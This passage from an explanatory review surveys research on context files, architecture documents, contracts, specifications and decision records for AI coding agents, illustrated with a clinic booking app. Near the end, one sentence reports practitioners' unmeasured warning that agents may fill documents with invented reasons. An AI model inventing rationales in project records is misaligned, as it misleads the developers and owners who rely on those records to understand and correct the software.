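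Only two of the experiments measured success, and their results don't conflict. In one, files written by agents lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the popular projects and 2 points on the others, while files written by developers raised it by 2.4 points. Each of these differences could be due to chance, although the developers' files did significantly better than the agents' files. Khatri's experiment is too small to settle whether the files help, because it would have detected even a 30-point increase in success only 57% of the time.

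The disagreement about effort comes partly from what the researchers counted. In Lulla and colleagues' runs, the median number of output tokens fell with a context file, but the median total rose by about 1% because the agent also had to read the file. The studies also used different files. Lulla and colleagues kept only projects whose files covered conventions, architecture and the project's purpose, and they chose changes of no more than 100 lines.

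Gloaguen and colleagues also found that agents spent the extra money following the instructions, which led them to run more tests and search more files. Agents used uv, a Python tool, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Overviews of the project did not help them reach the relevant code sooner, which weakens Lulla and colleagues' guess that agents save time by exploring less.

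A single line in a file can still be useful. One project in Khatri's experiment had a note that its full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the note in its prompt, Claude Code ran the whole suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished in about 34 minutes instead of 45. There were only five tasks, so that saving could be luck.

Khatri suggests that the earlier studies disagreed because each tested a different agent, and tasks that reveal an effect for one agent may be too easy or too hard for another. This explanation doesn't fit the results very well, because Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex, and its costs rose.

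The more important limit for the clinic is that all three experiments used existing projects and fairly clear requests. Lulla and colleagues had a model write each task description from the finished change, and Gloaguen and colleagues had an agent turn vague requests into precise ones. None of the experiments used tasks where the right answer depended on a reason found only in the file, such as the insurer's rule. The results are good evidence against having an agent summarise code it can read for itself, but weak evidence about recording facts the code doesn't contain.

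One of Khatri's failed tasks shows that a lack of skill can be hard to distinguish from a missing record. The agent had to keep users' login tokens valid. The project's developers refreshed each token before it expired, while the agent waited for a failure and tried again. Khatri counts this as a lack of skill in choosing a design, but a one-line decision record could have given the agent the developers' choice.

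The experiments also did not measure how tidy the code was. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that complexity rose less in projects with instructions for AI tools, but that commits rose by 28% to 38% whether or not a project had them. If the instructions help, they may affect how tidy the code is more than how much work gets done.

### Whether the files match the code

An agent that follows a context file needs the file to be accurate. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked context files from 3,346 open-source projects against the code, covering 41,090 statements about where files and folders are and 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others.

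Nearly all the statements about location were correct. About 5% named something the checking program couldn't find, but many of those were only examples or text the program misread, and the researchers estimate that 2.2% were real errors. When code moved and made a statement wrong, developers or agents had corrected or removed it in 61% of cases by the end of the study, usually in the same commit that moved the code. The rest had typically been wrong for 59 days. The study followed each file for only about two months, so it provides little evidence about files that are several years old.

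The rules were less reliable. The code already broke 33 of the 184 rules (18%) on the day somebody wrote them, and nearly all 33 stayed broken. In 26 of these cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first context file. One file banned the MUI library because the team was "actively removing it", but the code still used it in 132 places.

These rules seem to describe the program the team wanted. Suppose the clinic's context file has the rule "Only the bookings code may read patient records", but six older screens read them directly. A new employee would probably ask a colleague about the screens. An agent would have a rule and six examples that contradict it, and nobody has tested which it would follow. Ghimire and Damian recommend stating the goal, the current exceptions and the direction of change, which the clinic could do by adding one sentence.

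Ghimire and Damian cite a survey of popular GitHub projects in which 74% of the instructions for agents gave no reasons. Lulla and colleagues cite earlier work that found that context files focus on building, testing and implementation, and rarely cover security or performance. An owner who copies a typical file would therefore leave out much of what a one-sentence prompt leaves out.

### Describing the architecture to an agent

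In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) tested whether the form of an architecture document matters. Six models each built a small task-tracking service three times from each of five versions of the same design: plain prose, diagrams with numbered rules, a formal description of the service's addresses, a notation for software structure, and skeleton code. The design had seven parts, which could communicate only by posting messages to a shared channel. A Claude model scored the results from 1 to 10.

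For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the format made almost no difference, with averages between 8.33 and 8.50. It mattered more for weaker models. Gemini 2.5 Flash built a third of the 25 addresses where the service was supposed to accept requests when it worked from the prose version, and all of them when it worked from the skeleton code. Today's best models are stronger than Sonnet 4.6, so plain prose is probably enough for them. Prose is also the only one of the five formats that the clinic's owner could read.

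Canedo also ran Sonnet 4.6 three times with the features but no architecture. The average score fell from 8.42 with the prose document to 5.08, but this is weaker evidence for architecture documents than the size of the drop suggests. The score averages four marks, and two of them, for following the design and obeying its rules, account for about 72% of the drop. An agent that had never seen the design could hardly do well on those. The other two marks, for completeness and code quality, also fell, but completeness includes having the parts named in the design.

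All three programs built without the document worked and offered every required address, but the agent used a simpler structure with one shared data store. The experiment therefore shows that an agent won't come up with a particular design unless somebody describes it. It doesn't show that the simpler structure was worse for users or harder to change, because nobody tried to change it. All five documents included the reasons for the design, so the experiment can't show what those reasons added.

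More architectural rules can also make the result worse. Canedo cites an experiment by Dente and colleagues in which adding such rules to a fixed description of a service lowered performance by an average of 30 percentage points. The clinic's owner should ask for the rule that protects patients' records, but she has no reason to copy a list of popular design rules from another project.

### Rules that a program can check

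An agent can read a written rule and still break it. *VibeContract* (Wang, 2026) proposes turning requirements into contracts, an older programming idea. A precondition must hold before a piece of code runs, a postcondition must hold afterwards, and an invariant must always hold. For the clinic's booking function, the precondition might be that the slot is free, the postcondition that exactly one patient has it, and the invariant that no slot has two patients.

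In this method, the model divides the request into tasks, writes contracts for each task for a person to check, writes code that follows the contracts, and tests the code against them. Wang's example is the prompt "Build an ATM Java project for me". Without contracts, GPT-5.2 Instant wrote code that let somebody open an account with a negative balance or an invalid PIN. The new code, written with contracts, rejected both.

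Wang presents this as a vision with one worked example, not as a test. The model wrote the contracts from the same one-line prompt, so they could contain only what it inferred from that prompt. Wang checked them by hand and found them correct, but they include choices a bank might want to discuss. One requires every new account to start with a balance of zero or more, so the bank couldn't bring over a customer who was already overdrawn. Another treats the PIN as a number from 0 to 9999, so the program can't tell 0042 from 42.

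*CodeSpec* (2026) tests a related method, in which the specification itself can run as a check, so the check doesn't depend on anybody remembering to read it. The gain was modest. With the same model on 200 tasks that added features to existing projects, its agent passed 50% of the tests on average, compared with 43% for a very simple agent and 41% for Claude Code. It fully completed 28 tasks, while the other two completed 25 and 23. Each task cost 16 cents, compared with 9 or 10 cents for the other agents.

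### Keeping prompts and decisions

Contracts record what must be true, but not why. Saving each prompt in the message of the commit it produced is an easy way to keep some of the reasons. Cloudflare, an internet services company, did this for an open-source library that its engineers built largely with Claude. The library handles OAuth, a standard way for one app to get permission to use another.

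Storing prompts with commits has an advantage over keeping a separate chat log. A developer who wonders about the clinic's 15-minute limit can use the version history to find the commit that added that line and read the owner's own words. But a prompt contains a reason only if somebody typed one, and if the prompt was just a pasted error message, the commit will contain only the error. Agarwal and colleagues add that history can disappear when a team merges several commits into one, and that developers don't often read old commits. An agent could search them, but nobody seems to have tested whether that leads to better changes.

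Other tools keep more of the process. In *Cognitive Tours*, Storey (2026) lists SpecStory, which logs conversations with coding agents, and Bram, which also saves a person's approvals. Her own tool, Cognitive Tours, lets a developer prepare a guided tour for the next reader. The developer marks important points, such as a user's need, a decision, a piece of code, a test or an open question, then links them and writes a commentary. A tour for the clinic might start with the insurer's letter, go on to the 15-minute limit and its test, and end with the doctor's unanswered request for longer visits.

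AI helps with the upkeep by looking for outdated points and recent work that nobody has recorded. It then asks the developer what the team decided, why, and what alternatives it considered. A person writes the answers because Storey thinks people come to understand a system by working them out.

She has not yet evaluated the tool, but she describes using it after an evening of AI-assisted work in which she made more than 20 commits and recorded none of the decisions. The next day, the tool found that one of those decisions contradicted a decision record still marked as accepted. A new colleague would have learned from the records "the opposite of what the code did". She wrote the correction some days later and found the work tedious. She studies lost reasons and still left a false record in place for days, so a busy clinic owner will probably do worse.

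### Documents that go stale, grow long or go unread

Agarwal and colleagues distinguish two ways a specification and its code can stop matching. Suppose the specification says the app logs a receptionist out after 30 minutes. The code is wrong if the agent sets the limit to 60, but the specification is wrong if the clinic later decides on 60 and nobody updates it. An automatic comparison can find the mismatch in both cases, but somebody still has to know which number the clinic wants. One toolmaker said such a check worked only about half the time.

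About 82% of the specification files in the sample have only one recorded commit. This is weak evidence of neglect, because OpenSpec saves each finished change as a new document that nobody is meant to update. Old documents can still mislead an agent that treats them as current. The tools now keep these documents in different places, and researchers have not established which arrangement confuses agents least.

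Keeping a specification short is harder, because a program does something in every situation, and a specification that left nothing to the agent would have to cover every situation too. Agarwal and colleagues write that in some existing systems the specification can become larger than the code. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) puts Spec Kit's output at roughly eight files per specification. A typical project in Agarwal and colleagues' sample had 19 specifications of 673 words each, or nearly 13,000 words, which would take the clinic's owner about an hour to read.

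She doesn't need a complete specification, though. As when answering an agent's questions, she can focus on the rules where a wrong default would do real harm, such as those about records, money and the law.

Most of the tool users interviewed read the specifications they asked for only in part, or asked another agent to review them. In the sampled projects, 98% of specification files had a single author and bots wrote 69% of the comments on them, though people may have discussed them elsewhere. Careful review matters most when one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests. If it wrongly assumes that patients may cancel free of charge until midnight, all three will contain the same error and every test will pass. Agarwal and colleagues therefore advise people to write or approve the acceptance criteria themselves, even if an agent writes everything else.

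Some practitioners warn that agents may also fill documents with invented reasons, but nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. So far, missing reasons are the more visible problem, since most of the saved change records that Agarwal and colleagues describe explain what changed but not why.

### Matching the remedy to the loss

| Remedy | Requirements nobody stated | Choices nobody examined | Reasons nobody recorded |
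|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and a specification | Brings out those the owner can answer or recognise | Lists technical choices for somebody able to judge them | Helps only if somebody adds the reasons |
| Context file | Repeats known rules in later sessions | Little help | Can hold them, but usually doesn't |
| Architecture document | Little help | Helps if a person thought about the design before the agent built it | Helps if it includes decision records |
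| Contracts and tests | Protect a requirement once somebody has stated it | Can make a hidden default visible | No help |
| Prompts in commit messages | No help | No help | Keep a reason that the owner typed |
| Cognitive Tours | May bring gaps to light as open questions | Asks the author to explain choices, after the event | Designed for this, but untested |

Choices nobody examined are the hardest of the three to address by writing things down. A plan can list the database and where the app enforces its privacy rule without anyone having checked whether those choices are sound. To have them checked, the clinic's owner would need an engineer for an hour, or at least a second agent told to argue against the plan, and she would have to rely on their judgement.

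A single remedy can address the other two losses. An agent could write a test that tries to book a 20-minute visit for an insured patient and checks that the booking is refused. If the test fails, it would show the message "The public insurer forbids visits over 15 minutes. Ask the owner before changing this." The test protects the requirement, and anyone who breaks the rule sees the reason for it without having to remember to look it up.
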